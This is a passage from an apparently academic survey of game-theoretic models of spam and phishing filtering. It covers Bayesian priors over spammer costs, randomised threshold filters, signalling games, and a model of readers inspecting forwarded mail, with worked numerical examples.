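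The researchers used three families of prior (Gaussian, Gamma and lognormal) and varied the two parameters of each. They measured each filter's root mean squared error, the typical distance between a message's score and its label. The new Bayesian filter did better than the other three when the Gaussian or lognormal prior had a large mean or variance, or when the Gamma prior had a large shape or scale parameter. The Nash filter and ridge regression had fairly low errors when the prior was narrow but failed when it was wide.

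The Nash filter's failure fits the one-word example, and the lognormal prior shows why the mean can be so misleading. Guo and colleagues defined this prior by the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of c, and set each to 1 when they were not varying it. With those values, the median c is 2.7 and the mean is 4.5. Raising the standard deviation of the logarithm to 2 raises the mean c to 20 but leaves the median at 2.7. Since 84% of spammers then have a c below the mean, the Nash filter prepares for a spammer far more eager than most of those it will meet.

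The results are also hard to interpret because raising the spread of a lognormal prior raises its mean, as does raising either parameter of a Gamma prior. Only the Gaussian tests can widen the prior while keeping the mean fixed, but a Gaussian with a mean and standard deviation of 1 gives a negative c 16% of the time. Unless the negative values are cut off, those draws describe spammers who benefit from moving their messages further from the target.

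Guo and colleagues define an equilibrium in which the new Bayesian filter takes the spammer's strategy as given. But their training method minimises the filter's expected cost after substituting the spammer's best response, as a filter that moved first would. In the one-word game, that method gives a weight of 0.30, while the equilibrium weight is 0.40. So the new filter may have beaten the older algorithm partly because it was solving a more favourable game, not only because it was a better solver. Naveiro and Ríos Insua had suggested a Bayesian Stackelberg game as a next step, and the new method in effect solves one.

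The error measure also doesn't reliably show how well a filter sorts mail. Suppose a filter blocks messages with scores above 0.5. A spam message with a score of 1.8 is blocked but counts as an error of 0.8, while one with a score of 0.45 gets through and counts as an error of only 0.55. Guo and colleagues say that logistic losses suit spam filtering better, and their theorems cover such losses. But the spam experiment used only squared losses and left out both algorithms that can handle other losses. It therefore supports the claim that a prior helps a regression withstand a simulated spammer, but doesn't show how much less spam would reach an inbox.

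### When the prior is wrong

In the Spambase tests, the spammer's costs came from the same prior that the Bayesian filters used in training. A real operator has no such guarantee. The one-word game shows how much a wrong prior can matter. Suppose half of spammers are eager, as before, but the filter believes in a different share. It moves first, and spammers respond to the weight it chooses:

| Share of eager spammers the filter believes in | Filter's weight | Filter's average cost |
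|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.795 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.777 |
| 50% (correct) | 0.30 | 0.734 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.765 |

Underestimating the share of eager spammers by 40 percentage points does more harm than overestimating it by 40, so some pessimism is sensible here too. But even a poor prior is better than ignoring disguise. A small error in the prior also has only a small effect, because this filter can adjust its weights gradually. In the small game, by contrast, the filter switched from never being strict to being strict 3/4 of the time when q passed 2/5.

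A filter with a correct prior still does much worse than one that knows the spammer's type. If the filter could tell the two types apart and choose a weight for each, its average cost would be 0.66, compared with 0.734 under the correct prior. This gap of 0.07 is larger than the loss from any of the wrong beliefs in the table.

An operator might try to estimate the prior from past mail. This is difficult because inferring c requires comparing the original message with its disguised version, and past spam contains only the disguised version. Brückner and colleagues could not estimate even a single penalty rate for their static game from 2,000 recent messages, and a prior over c requires a whole distribution. If the spammer's cᵢ varies from message to message, the operator also has to specify how the values are related, for example whether a spammer who is eager to deliver one message is eager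 to deliver them all.

*Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for games in general. Its players have to learn how types are distributed, and the paper analyzes what they can learn from limited data. *Playing to Learn Better* (2020) builds on the game of Großhans and colleagues, but its learner chooses among several classifiers and its attacker chooses among different strengths of distortion.

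The spammer may need to know the prior too. If both sides choose at the same time, a spammer must know the filter's prior, the value it places on each message and the mail it was trained on to predict its weights. Spammers probably don't know all this, which is one objection to assuming a common prior. If the filter moves first, spammers who can observe it don't need to know the prior.

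## Filters that randomise

A filter with a prior over the spammer's costs still uses one fixed list of weights, and a spammer who works out those weights knows which messages will pass. In the small game, the filter was strict only 3/4 of the time, so the spammer could not predict which setting it would use. Filters with far more than two settings can also randomise in this way.

### A sender who may not be a spammer

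The classification game of Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, puts no limit on the shape of the filter. The filter may use any rule that sorts possible messages into spam and legitimate mail, and it may pick its rule at random. The sender is an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user, who shows features v with a fixed probability P(v). Both players know P and all the payoffs, and they choose at the same time:

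Attacker's payoff = R(v), minus c_d if the filter flags v

Filter's payoff = −(attacker's payoff) − ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (share of ordinary users flagged)

R(v) is the attacker's reward, c_d is the amount the attacker loses when detected, and c_fa is the amount the filter loses from a false alarm. The ratio (1 − p)/p is the number of ordinary users for each attacker, so the filter's payoff is measured per attacker. The filter also gains c_d when it catches an attacker, because c_d stands for the future attacks prevented.

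An attacker in this model keeps the reward R(v) even when caught. The paper concedes that this assumption doesn't fit email that a filter blocks before anyone sees it, since that email earns the spammer nothing. The assumption fits malicious apps and fake news better, because they do their harm before anyone removes them. It also fits a mail provider that closes accounts for sending spam. By the time the provider acts, people have received the messages, and the spammer loses only the account.

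### Three sending rates

As an example with invented numbers, suppose accounts send mail at a low, medium or high rate, which is worth 1, 2 or 3 to a spammer. A spammer loses 4 if the account is closed, and the provider loses 8 if it closes an honest account. Half of all accounts belong to spammers. Of the honest ones, 60% send at the low rate, 30% at the medium rate and 10% at the high rate.

If the provider announces a fixed rule, spammers adjust to it:

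| Accounts the provider closes | Spammer's best rate | Spammer's payoff | Provider's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 3 | 3 |
| High rate | Medium | 2 | 2.8 |
| Medium and high rate | Low | 1 | 4.2 |
| All | High | −1 | 7 |

The provider can do better by randomising. In equilibrium, it closes no accounts 50% of the time, only high-rate accounts 25% of the time, and both medium- and high-rate accounts 25% of the time. A medium-rate account therefore has a 25% chance of being closed, and a high-rate account has a 50% chance. Spammers send at the low rate 20% of the time, the medium rate 60% and the high rate 20%.

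The spammer earns 1 at the low rate, 2 − 4 × 1/4 = 1 at the medium rate, and 3 − 4 × 1/2 = 1 at the high rate, so changing rates doesn't help. By closing high-rate accounts, the provider gains 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 from spammers and loses 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 on honest users. For medium-rate accounts, the gain and the loss are both 2.4. For low-rate accounts, the gain is 0.8 and the loss is 4.8, so the provider should leave those alone. The provider's total loss is 2, compared with 2.8 under the best fixed rule.

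That loss stays at 2 whichever rate the spammer picks. False alarms account for 1 on average, and the spammer's payoff of 1 makes up the rest. More generally, the paper proves that the filter's equilibrium strategy gives it the best possible guarantee against any attacker, including one who runs a script without thinking about the filter. The small game offered no such protection, since a filter that was strict 3/4 of the time lost 2.75 if the spammer disguised everything.

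### Why thresholds are enough

The provider in the example used only threshold rules, which flag everything worth at least a certain amount to the attacker. It could also have closed medium-rate accounts and spared high-rate ones, but it would have gained nothing. This holds in general, and the proof has three steps.

The payoffs depend on the filter's strategy only through the probability that it flags each v, so two mixtures of rules that are equally likely to flag each v give both players the same payoffs.

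Second, this probability never falls as the reward rises, at least among features that some ordinary users show. If the attacker never uses v, flagging it would only produce false alarms, so the filter does not flag it. If the attacker uses two different v's, both must give the same expected payoff, so the one with the higher reward must carry a higher risk of detection.

Third, a mixture of thresholds can produce any set of probabilities that rises with the reward. To flag the low, medium and high rates with probabilities 0, 1/4 and 1/2, the provider sets the threshold at the medium rate with probability 1/4, sets it at the high rate with probability 1/4, and flags nothing with probability 1/2.

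With five yes-or-no features, this reduces the more than four billion possible rules to 33 thresholds. The filter combines the features through R(v), the value of a message to the attacker, and applies the threshold to that value. Logistic regression instead draws a straight boundary through the features, so if R has a different shape, no choice of word weights gives the optimal filter. To apply the threshold, however, the filter has to know R for every possible message.

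### Computing the equilibrium

The game is not zero-sum, but it can be converted into a zero-sum game with the same equilibria, which makes it easy to solve. The false-alarm cost depends only on the filter's choice, so adding it to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing which v is best for the attacker.

Linear programming can solve zero-sum games. Let π(v) be the probability of flagging v, and let a be the most that the attacker can earn. The filter's problem is then to

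minimise a + ((1 − p)/p) c_fa Σ P(v) π(v)

subject to a ≥ R(v) − c_d π(v) and 0 ≤ π(v) ≤ 1 for every v.

For a given a, the filter should flag each v just often enough to hold the attacker to a. That probability is (R(v) − a)/c_d, or zero if the reward is already below a. In the account example:

| Most the spammer can earn (a) | Chance of closure at low, medium and high rates | Provider's loss |
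|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50%, 75%, 100% | 4 |
| 1 | 0%, 25%, 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 0%, 0%, 25% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 3 |

The loss changes in a straight line between these values, so the best choice is a = 1, as before.

A computer can solve such a program in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of possible messages. The paper also gives a faster algorithm based on the form of the solution. Inside the range of thresholds that the filter uses, each threshold has a probability equal to the step up in reward divided by c_d, here 1/4, so the algorithm only has to find where the range begins and where to put the leftover probability. But the number of possible messages doubles with each yes-or-no feature, so twenty features give more than a million.

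### The shape of the equilibrium

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio had solved a simpler version in 2012, in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*. The strategic player in their game is a "spy", who chooses how many times to attack a file server and corresponds to the spammer in the account example. The player they call the "spammer" corresponds to an honest user. It is not strategic, and attacks a mail server most of the time and the file server occasionally, with known probabilities.

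The defender watches for N periods and classifies the intruder as a spy if the number of hits reaches a threshold. In most cases no pair of fixed choices is stable because, as Dritsoula and colleagues explain, the spy wants to stay just below the threshold, while the defender wants the threshold to equal the spy's number of hits. The exception is a spy who loses so little by being caught that attacking at full strength is always best.

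If each hit is worth c_a to the spy, the equilibrium takes one of two forms:

| | Lowest threshold in the range | Each higher threshold, up to N | Never accuse anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form | 0 | c_a/c_d | The remaining probability |
| Second form | The remaining probability | c_a/c_d | 0 |

One example has seven periods, and the non-strategic intruder hits the file server in each with probability 0.1. Spies make up 20% of intruders. A spy who is detected loses the value of 15 hits, and the defender loses the value of 23 hits for a false alarm. The defender uses each threshold from 2 to 7 with probability 1/15 and accuses nobody the other 60% of the time. In another example, 80% of intruders are spies and both losses equal the value of 10 hits. The defender then uses each threshold from 1 to 7 with probability 1/10 and accuses everybody the other 30% of the time.

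The defender uses a threshold of 7, even though almost nobody hits the file server seven times, because without it seven hits would be no riskier than six and would earn more, so the spy would switch to seven.

The spy imitates the non-strategic intruder, but only over the more rewarding numbers of hits. In the first example, the non-strategic intruder makes two or more hits 15% of the time and the spy does so 92% of the time. Within that range, each of the spy's probabilities is about six times the non-strategic intruder's. The account example has the same pattern. Spammers use the medium and high rates in the ratio 3 to 1, as honest users do, but they use each rate twice as often.

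The later paper used this kind of equilibrium to examine whether an extra feature is worth adding to a defender's detector. In its simulation, the defender started with one feature, the number of times a user accessed a valuable server, and then added a measure of how often the user's connections to other machines failed. The defender gained most while the attacker didn't know about the second feature. Once the attacker knew and both sides had adjusted, the defender still did better than with one feature, but most of the gain had disappeared. A filter designer who judges a new signal by how well it catches last month's spam will overestimate its lasting value, because the spammers had not yet adjusted to it.

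### Several types of attacker

So far the only uncertainty has been whether the filter faces an attacker. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) adds uncertainty about what the attacker wants. The attacker is one of m types, and the filter has a prior over them. An attacker of type i gains uᵢ(v) if v gets through and loses dᵢ(v) if the filter flags it, where uᵢ and dᵢ can be any functions of v. In email, uᵢ(v) could be the profit from a delivered message and dᵢ(v) the cost of writing and sending a flagged one. This removes the earlier game's main mismatch with email. The loss from a false alarm may also vary between messages.

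To limit type i to an average payoff of Gᵢ, the filter must flag every v often enough that

uᵢ(v) − π(v) (uᵢ(v) + dᵢ(v)) ≤ Gᵢ

The smallest probability that does this for all types at once is

π(v) = the largest of 0 and (uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ)/(uᵢ(v) + dᵢ(v)) over all types i

The filter therefore only has to choose m numbers, G₁ to Gₘ, however many messages are possible. Lower values reduce the losses from successful attacks but increase those from false alarms. The filter then draws a number t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and flags every message whose π(v) is at least t. If the payoffs are linear in the features, each such rule is equivalent to running one linear filter per type and flagging every message that at least one of them flags.

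In the account example, suppose that half of spammers use disposable accounts, so that losing one costs them 2 instead of 4, and that the provider's gain from closing one also falls to 2. The results are:

| What the provider knows | Chance of closure at low, medium and high rates | Provider's loss |
|---|---|---|
| All spammers lose 4 | 0%, 25%, 50% | 2 |
| All spammers lose 2 | 0%, 0%, 50% | 2.4 |
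| Half lose 4 and half lose 2 | 0%, 0%, 50% | 2.4 |

A provider that could tell the two types apart would lose 2.2 on average, so the uncertainty adds 0.2 to its loss. It stops closing medium-rate accounts because it gains too little from closing disposable ones. Spammers with valuable accounts then always send at the medium rate and earn 2, compared with 1 when the provider knew their type. Roussillon and Loiseau found the same effect in a simulation with two types. Each type did better when the filter also had to defend against the other, and a type could attack more aggressively when it was rare.

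The filter's equilibrium strategy is again min-max, meaning it maximises the filter's lowest possible average payoff. As before, this is because, apart from false alarms, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the attacker's best strategy is also the worst one for the filter. This guarantee holds whatever each type does, but a filter with a wrong prior about how common the types are can still do worse than expected.

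Equating the attacker's gain with the filter's loss is also a strong assumption for spam. Roussillon and Loiseau defend it with the example of bank fraud, where the bank has to repay what the thief takes, and note that their results still hold if the filter loses a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain. But a spammer's sales need not be proportional to how much the message annoys recipients. An advertisement for a useful product may earn more and annoy people less than one for a product nobody wants. Non-zero-sum models were supposed to allow for such differences, but in this one only false alarms make the game non-zero-sum.

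### What the filter can learn from data

Choosing G₁ to Gₘ exactly requires knowing how ordinary users behave and how common each type is. Roussillon and Loiseau show that a filter can instead use a labelled sample of N past messages. It replaces the true averages in its payoff with sample averages and solves a linear program whose size depends on N, not on the number of possible messages. As N grows, the probability that the resulting strategy is not optimal falls exponentially, although the rate can be very slow. Even in the worst case, the expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

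They illustrated the method on 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. They replaced the real fraudsters with a simulated one who gains the amount A of an undetected transaction and nothing from a detected one. Blocking an honest transaction costs the bank a fraction of A. With one type of fraudster, the optimal rule flags a transaction above G with probability 1 − G/A, where G is the fraudster's average gain from such a transaction. When the bank lost 0.006 of A per blocked honest transaction, the filter flagged a €700 transaction about 90% of the time, which corresponds to a G of about €70. When the bank lost 0.074 of A, the filter flagged the same transaction about 10% of the time, and G was about €630.

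An artificial game with four types and 19 yes-or-no features had 524,288 possible messages. Samples of only 100 examples gave the filter nearly the best possible payoff, although they never produced exactly the optimal strategy. Such small samples were enough because the attackers were strategic, so the filter needed to consider only their best responses. If spam followed an arbitrary fixed pattern instead, any possible rule could be the best filter, and 100 examples would do little to identify it.

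The filter can also learn as messages arrive. If it faces an attacker of type i, it lowers Gᵢ slightly and so becomes stricter towards that type. If it faces an ordinary user whom it might have flagged, it raises the G responsible. The steps shrink over time, in proportion to 1/√t after t messages. The measure of success is regret, the filter's total loss minus what the best fixed strategy would have lost, counting how attackers would have responded to that strategy. After T messages it is at most

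D²√T/2 + (√T − 1/2) L²

where D measures how widely the filter's settings can range and L how sharply its loss can change with them. The average regret per message therefore goes to zero. A filter that learned a separate probability for every message would have a D² equal to the number of possible messages, 524,288 in the artificial game. When the filter learns only the G's, D depends on the range of payoffs and the number of types.

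Neither method requires the operator to know the prior, but both require labels that show which type of attacker sent each attack, and knowledge of what each type would gain or lose from every message in the sample. This information is hard to get. The online version also requires the sender's type to be revealed to the filter after each decision. None of the experiments used email, where a provider that blocks a message may never find out for certain that it was spam, let alone how much its sender valued the account.

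### Random word weights

Rota Bulò and colleagues add randomness to a different model, the static prediction game. The filter draws each word weight from a normal distribution whose mean and variance it chooses. The spammer does the same for each feature of each message. Both players minimise their average costs. The random filter is a version of the Nash SVM.

The static game already has an equilibrium without randomness, so randomness isn't needed to make the players' strategies settle. Rota Bulò and colleagues added it because a filter trained against one precise attack may rest on overly pessimistic assumptions and block legitimate mail. They expected a randomised spammer to be a milder opponent in training. They also hoped that uncertainty about the filter's weights would force attackers to change more words.

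The TREC 2007 test described earlier also included the randomised filter. Under attack, the randomised filter and Invar-SVM caught more spam than an ordinary SVM, but the Nash SVM did not. The filters used the 1,000 most informative words and classified about 2,000 messages in each of five repetitions. In a similar test on 11,944 PDF files, about half of them malicious, the randomised filter and Invar-SVM again did best under attack, but they caught slightly less than the other filters when there was no attack.

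These results support the randomised filter but provide little evidence that randomness itself helps. The simulated attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier, so the filter could not have benefited from being unpredictable. The filter and Invar-SVM, which is not random, both did well because they spread their weights evenly. Training against a varied opponent may encourage even weights, but Rota Bulò and colleagues leave open how the robustness relates to the random strategies.

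### Could a mail provider do this?

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* observes that most spam filters use thresholds to balance the two kinds of error, but that their classifiers are deterministic. Read literally, the equilibrium prediction is therefore right about the thresholds but wrong about the randomness. The paper argues that both sides have a reason to be unpredictable, and cites studies of sport in which players mixed their moves at about the equilibrium rates, probably by learning from experience. No single provider has to randomise, because a spammer who writes to customers of many providers, each with its own fixed threshold, faces much the same odds as one who writes to a single provider that randomises.

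A provider that wanted to randomise would have to decide how often to draw a new threshold. If it keeps one for a week, spammers can find it with test accounts. In the account example, a spammer who knows the current threshold sends at the highest safe rate and earns 2.25 on average instead of 1. The provider then loses 3.25, more than the 2.8 it would lose with the best fixed rule, which doesn't need to be kept secret.

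Drawing a new threshold for every message has the opposite problem, because a blocked spammer can send the message again and hope for a better draw. This happens in the model of Eaton and colleagues, where a filter that judges each variant independently gives the spammer a reason to send more of them.

A filter that blocks individual messages would avoid both problems if it assigned each recipient a random threshold and kept it fixed. Sending the same message twice to one person would achieve nothing. Spammers could use test accounts to learn the range of thresholds but not a particular target's threshold, and in equilibrium the range alone doesn't help them. However, some people would always receive more spam than others, and some would always lose more legitimate mail, for no reason that the provider could give them.

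Most personal mail would be unaffected, because the optimal filters never flag a message that is worth too little to any attacker, such as a note to a friend. The randomness would affect legitimate mail that resembles profitable spam, such as newsletters and special offers. Recipients might not notice, since people seldom miss a newsletter they weren't expecting. Senders would notice that the same newsletter reached some subscribers and not others, and they would find no reason for it in the text. An honest user whose account the provider closed would have a stronger complaint, because an identical account might still be open.

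How often this happened would depend on how much the provider minds false alarms. In the account example, the provider closes 12.5% of honest accounts, including half of those that send at the high rate, which no real provider could defend. If the penalty for closing an honest account is 20 instead of 8, the provider closes only a quarter of high-rate accounts, which includes 2.5% of all honest accounts. If the penalty is above 40, ten times the gain from catching a spammer, it closes no accounts and stops randomising. In the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was at least ten times the gain from a correct decision. With penalties that high, a filter should act only on messages that honest people almost never send, which leaves it little to randomise over.

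## Messages as signals of who sent them

The randomised filters flagged messages according to what an attacker would gain from them. In a signalling game, the filter instead judges what a message reveals about its sender, who alone knows whether they are honest. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes the standard version, in which the sender is either benign or malicious and the message need not match the sender's type.

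### A style that spammers can imitate

Suppose honest mail always looks formal. In this example, which uses invented payoffs, a spammer loses nothing by writing casually, loses 1 by imitating the formal style, and gains 4 if the filter delivers the message. The filter loses 5 by delivering a spam message and 10 by blocking an honest one.

Only spammers write casually, so the filter blocks all casual mail. If a formal message is spam with probability μ, the filter's expected loss is 5μ if it delivers the message and 10(1 − μ) if it blocks it. The filter should deliver formal mail if μ is below 2/3 and block it if above.

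The value of μ depends on what spammers do. If a share p of all mail is spam and a spammer imitates with probability m, Bayes' rule gives

μ = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

At 50% spam, μ is at most 1/2, even if every spammer imitates. The filter delivers all formal mail, so every spammer imitates and earns 4 − 1 = 3. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, because both types send the same message and the filter cannot use it to tell them apart.

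When 80% of mail is spam, there is no equilibrium in which all spammers imitate formal mail or none do. If all of them imitated, the probability μ that a formal message is spam would be 0.8 and the filter would block formal mail, so each spammer would lose 1 and go back to casual writing. If none imitated, the filter would deliver all formal mail and imitation would be profitable. In equilibrium both sides randomise. Half the spammers imitate, so μ is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3 and the filter is indifferent between delivering and blocking formal mail. The filter delivers formal mail with probability 1/4, so imitation earns 4 × 1/4 − 1 = 0, the same as writing casually.

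The game has no fully separating equilibrium, in which a message's style always reveals the sender's type. If spammers always wrote casually, the filter would deliver every formal message, and a spammer who switched to the formal style would earn 3 instead of 0. Separation is possible only if imitating the formal style lowers a spammer's payoff by at least as much as delivery raises it.

| Share of mail that is spam | Spammers who imitate | Formal mail delivered | Spam delivered | Filter's loss per honest message |
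|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 10 |
| 90% | 22% | 25% | 5.6% | 10 |

The last column implies that the filter that judges by style does no better than the better of two blind rules, delivering everything or blocking everything. Delivering everything would lose 5 per honest message at 50% spam, and blocking everything would lose 10 at any level of spam. Above two-thirds spam, the style-based filter also blocks three-quarters of honest mail, which would make it useless to any real mail provider.

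Raising the cost of imitation does not reduce the filter's total loss until the cost passes 4, when spammers stop imitating and the loss falls to zero. Below that point, as in the small game, a higher cost changes only the filter's behaviour. If 80% of mail is spam and imitation costs 3 instead of 1, half the spammers still imitate, but the filter delivers formal mail with probability 3/4. Honest senders then lose only a quarter of their mail, but 37.5% of spam gets through, and the filter's total loss is still 10.

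### Beliefs about messages that nobody sends

These are perfect Bayesian equilibria, so the filter must respond optimally to each message given its belief about who sent it. At 80% spam, a filter that could commit to delivering slightly less than a quarter of formal mail would lose only about 7.5 per honest message, because spammers would not gain by imitating honest senders. But then every formal message would be honest, and the filter's best response would be to deliver them all. A filter that can reconsider after reading each message cannot credibly commit to delivering so few, so it does worse than the committed filters of the Stackelberg games.

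Under the formal definition in *Deception by Design* (2015), the receiver may believe anything after a message that no type sends. At 50% spam nobody writes casually, so applying Bayes' rule to a casual message gives zero divided by zero. This doesn't matter in the example, because only a spammer could have written such a message. It matters more if honest senders can choose their style too. Suppose delivery is also worth 4 to them and writing formally lowers their payoff by 0.5. There is still an equilibrium in which everyone writes formally, because the filter treats any casual message as spam and no casual message ever arrives to correct that belief. There is another in which everyone writes casually, the filter delivers everything, and both types of sender are better off. The model alone doesn't determine which to expect.

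### Evidence that the sender doesn't control

In the example, a successful imitation is perfect, but real disguises leave traces, such as a link whose text doesn't match its destination. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) add a detector that sometimes gives a warning when the sender is deceiving the receiver. They find that good detectors eliminate some of the equilibria.

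The formal-mail example shows how that can happen. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that a detector gives a warning for 80% of imitations and 10% of honest messages. If every spammer imitated, a formal message with a warning would be spam with probability 89%, and the filter would block it. Imitation would then earn 4 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, so pooling is no longer an equilibrium. In the new equilibrium, only a quarter of spammers imitate. The filter delivers all formal mail without a warning and blocks 15/16 of formal mail with a warning. Its loss per honest message falls from 5 to 1.25.

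A detector that caught only half of the imitations would not change the spammers' behaviour, because imitation would still earn 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1. The filter's loss would fall to 3.5, but only because it would stop some of the spam. The detector has to catch more than three-quarters of imitations to deter any of them in this example.

### Phishing mail as a signalling game

L'Huillier, Weber and Figueroa turned this kind of game into a working classifier for phishing mail. They proposed the method in *Online phishing classification using adversarial data mining and signaling games* (2009) and developed it further in *Adversarial classification using signaling games with an application to phishing detection* (Figueroa, L'Huillier and Weber, 2017).

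A game in which every possible email is a separate message would be far too large to solve, so the model represents each email as a list of features. Some are structural, such as the email's links, its embedded code and the result from an ordinary spam filter. Others come from the text, after word endings and very common words are removed. Three methods are used to find text features. One groups the phishing emails into clusters and picks the words with the most weight in each cluster. Another, singular value decomposition, compresses the table of words and messages into a few dimensions that roughly preserve the distances between messages. The third is a topic model, which treats each email as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. A text feature is kept if singular value decomposition and at least one of the other methods select it.

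The emails then fall into k kinds, each represented by its centroid, the average position of its members. The modeller must choose k to suit the application. The game starts with a random draw of the sender's type, which specifies whether the sender is regular or malicious and which of the k kinds of message it would prefer to send. There are thus 2k types, and each type t has a prior probability p(t). The filter is therefore uncertain about both whether the sender is malicious and what a malicious sender wants.

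A malicious sender may send its preferred kind of message or mimic another kind. A "mimetic function" gives the probability of each choice. The payoffs take account of the distance between centroids, so it matters how far a message is from the one the sender would have liked to send. The classifier has four basic payoffs: a gain for each correct decision, ε_M on malicious mail and ε_R on regular mail, and a cost for each mistake, γ_M and γ_R. Leaving distances aside, it should call a message malicious if the probability of malice is above

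(ε_R + γ_R) / (ε_M + γ_M + ε_R + γ_R)

With no gains and with costs of 5 and 10, this is the 2/3 of the formal-mail example.

The probability itself comes from Bayes' rule. If σ(x|t) is the probability that type t sends message x, the classifier's belief is

μ(t|x) = p(t) σ(x|t) / Σ p(t′) σ(x|t′)

where the sum runs over all types t′. Adding up μ(t|x) over the malicious types gives the probability that x is malicious.

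To find σ, Figueroa and colleagues use Gambit, a standard software package for solving games, to compute a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. The usual version makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βu), where u is its expected payoff and β measures how precisely the players choose. In the formal-mail example at 80% spam, a β of 1 gives 60% of spammers imitating and 36% of formal mail delivered. With a β of 5, the figures are 53% and 26%, close to the 50% and 25% of the exact equilibrium. The method also determines beliefs after messages that would otherwise go unsent, because players who sometimes make mistakes send every message occasionally, so Bayes' rule always applies. Figueroa and colleagues mention the large literature on other ways to rule out unreasonable equilibria.

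The game's solution then becomes an input to a classifier that learns from messages one at a time. The 2009 version uses it as prior knowledge in a weighted-margin support vector machine, which can require a wider margin for some training messages than for others. The 2017 version adds simpler methods that adjust their parameters after each mistake, and a new "adversary-aware" support vector machine.

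The tests used public collections, with phishing emails gathered by Nazario and regular mail from the SpamAssassin project. L'Huillier and colleagues called their classifier "highly competitive" with earlier online algorithms, and the 2017 paper called its approach "competitive" with the benchmarks, but neither description means that the game-based classifiers performed better. A later thesis from the University of Chile, *Aplicación de un modelo de aprendizaje basado en la experiencia*, describes such models as far superior, in tests on real data, to typical classifiers that ignore game theory.

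Even a clear win would be weak evidence about the equilibrium because, as in the tests of the Nash filters, the senders had never faced the classifier. The phishing and the regular mail also come from different sources, so a classifier can score well by recognising the source. The payoffs are assumed, with some values taken from the 2004 experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, and nobody measured what a phisher loses by sending a less convincing email.

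The thesis objects instead to these models' assumption that the adversary knows the classifier's preferences and can choose its messages accordingly. It keeps the structure of a signalling game but drops this assumption, along with the assumption that the players can observe each other's actions. Its players learn from experience, an approach that belongs with the repeated games in the next section.

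### A reader who can also inspect the mail

The games described so far leave out the person who must read and believe a delivered message before it does damage. *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers* (Ball, Bono and colleagues, 2022) adds this reader. The filter receives an imperfect warning about each message and either blocks it or forwards it. The reader decides how carefully to inspect forwarded mail and then accepts or ignores each message.

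The reader gains b by accepting a legitimate message, loses c₁ if a legitimate message is blocked or ignored, and loses c₂ by accepting a malicious one. Inspection costs κ times the uncertainty it is expected to remove, measured as mutual information. In the main version, the filter has the same payoffs as the reader, including the cost of inspection.

The reader's behaviour depends on q, the share of forwarded mail that is malicious. Two thresholds matter:

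q_H = (e^(b/κ) − e^(−c₁/κ)) / (e^(b/κ) − e^(−(c₁+c₂)/κ))

q_L = q_H e^(−c₂/κ)

The reader trusts every message when q is below q_L, ignores every message when q is above q_H, and finds inspection worthwhile only in between. With the losses of the formal-mail example (b = 0, c₁ = 10, c₂ = 5) and κ = 3.175, q_L is 20% and q_H is 96.6%.

If the amount of malicious mail is fixed, a better filter never hurts but may not help. Suppose 99% of incoming mail is malicious and the filter wrongly flags 10% of legitimate messages. If it catches 60% of malicious mail, 97.8% of what it forwards is still malicious, and the reader ignores it all. Catching 70% lowers this share only to 97.1%, and the reader still ignores everything. Catching 80% lowers it to 95.7%, and the reader starts to inspect the forwarded mail.

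Ball and colleagues also consider a filter that ignores the reader's effort, perhaps because its makers care only about detection rates. This filter has an incentive to forward doubtful mail and leave the reader to sort it out. The reader expects this, and unless the filter is accurate enough, both the filter and the reader can end up worse off than if the filter could commit to blocking any mail its warnings flagged.

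The results change again when an attacker chooses how much malicious mail to send. This attacker wants the reader to accept as many malicious messages as possible and pays nothing to send them. Ball and colleagues proved that the reader never inspects messages in equilibrium. The attacker sends just enough to raise the malicious share of forwarded mail to q_L, where the reader still trusts everything. In the example, if the filter forwards all mail, the attacker sends 25 malicious messages for every 100 legitimate ones, and the reader accepts all 25. If the attacker sent 100 instead, the reader would start inspecting and accept only about 24 of them.

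An attacker who sends four times too much loses only one victim in 25 and might easily fail to notice. The prediction that nobody ever inspects their mail therefore depends on the attacker being very well informed.

The other result is that a better filter can make both the filter and the reader worse off. Let the filter catch 60% of malicious mail at first, with false warnings for 10% of legitimate mail. Against 25 malicious messages per 100 legitimate ones, acting on its warnings would save 0.6 × 25 × 5 = 75 and cost 0.1 × 100 × 10 = 100, so in the best equilibrium the filter forwards everything. Now suppose an improved filter catches 95%, with only 2% false warnings. It can't resist acting on such good warnings, and the attacker makes up for the blocked mail by sending more:

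| Per 100 legitimate messages | Weak filter | Improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages sent | 25 | 490 |
| Malicious messages the reader accepts | 25 | 24.5 |
| Legitimate messages blocked | 0 | 2 |
| Loss to filter and reader | 125 | 142.5 |

The attacker sends almost twenty times as much, the reader accepts nearly as many malicious messages as before, and two legitimate messages are lost as well. In general this happens when the ratio of the weak filter's catch rate to its false-warning rate is below

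((b + c₁)/c₂) × (1 − q_L)/q_L

which is 8 here, and the improvement is large enough. A filter that could commit to forwarding everything would avoid the extra loss.

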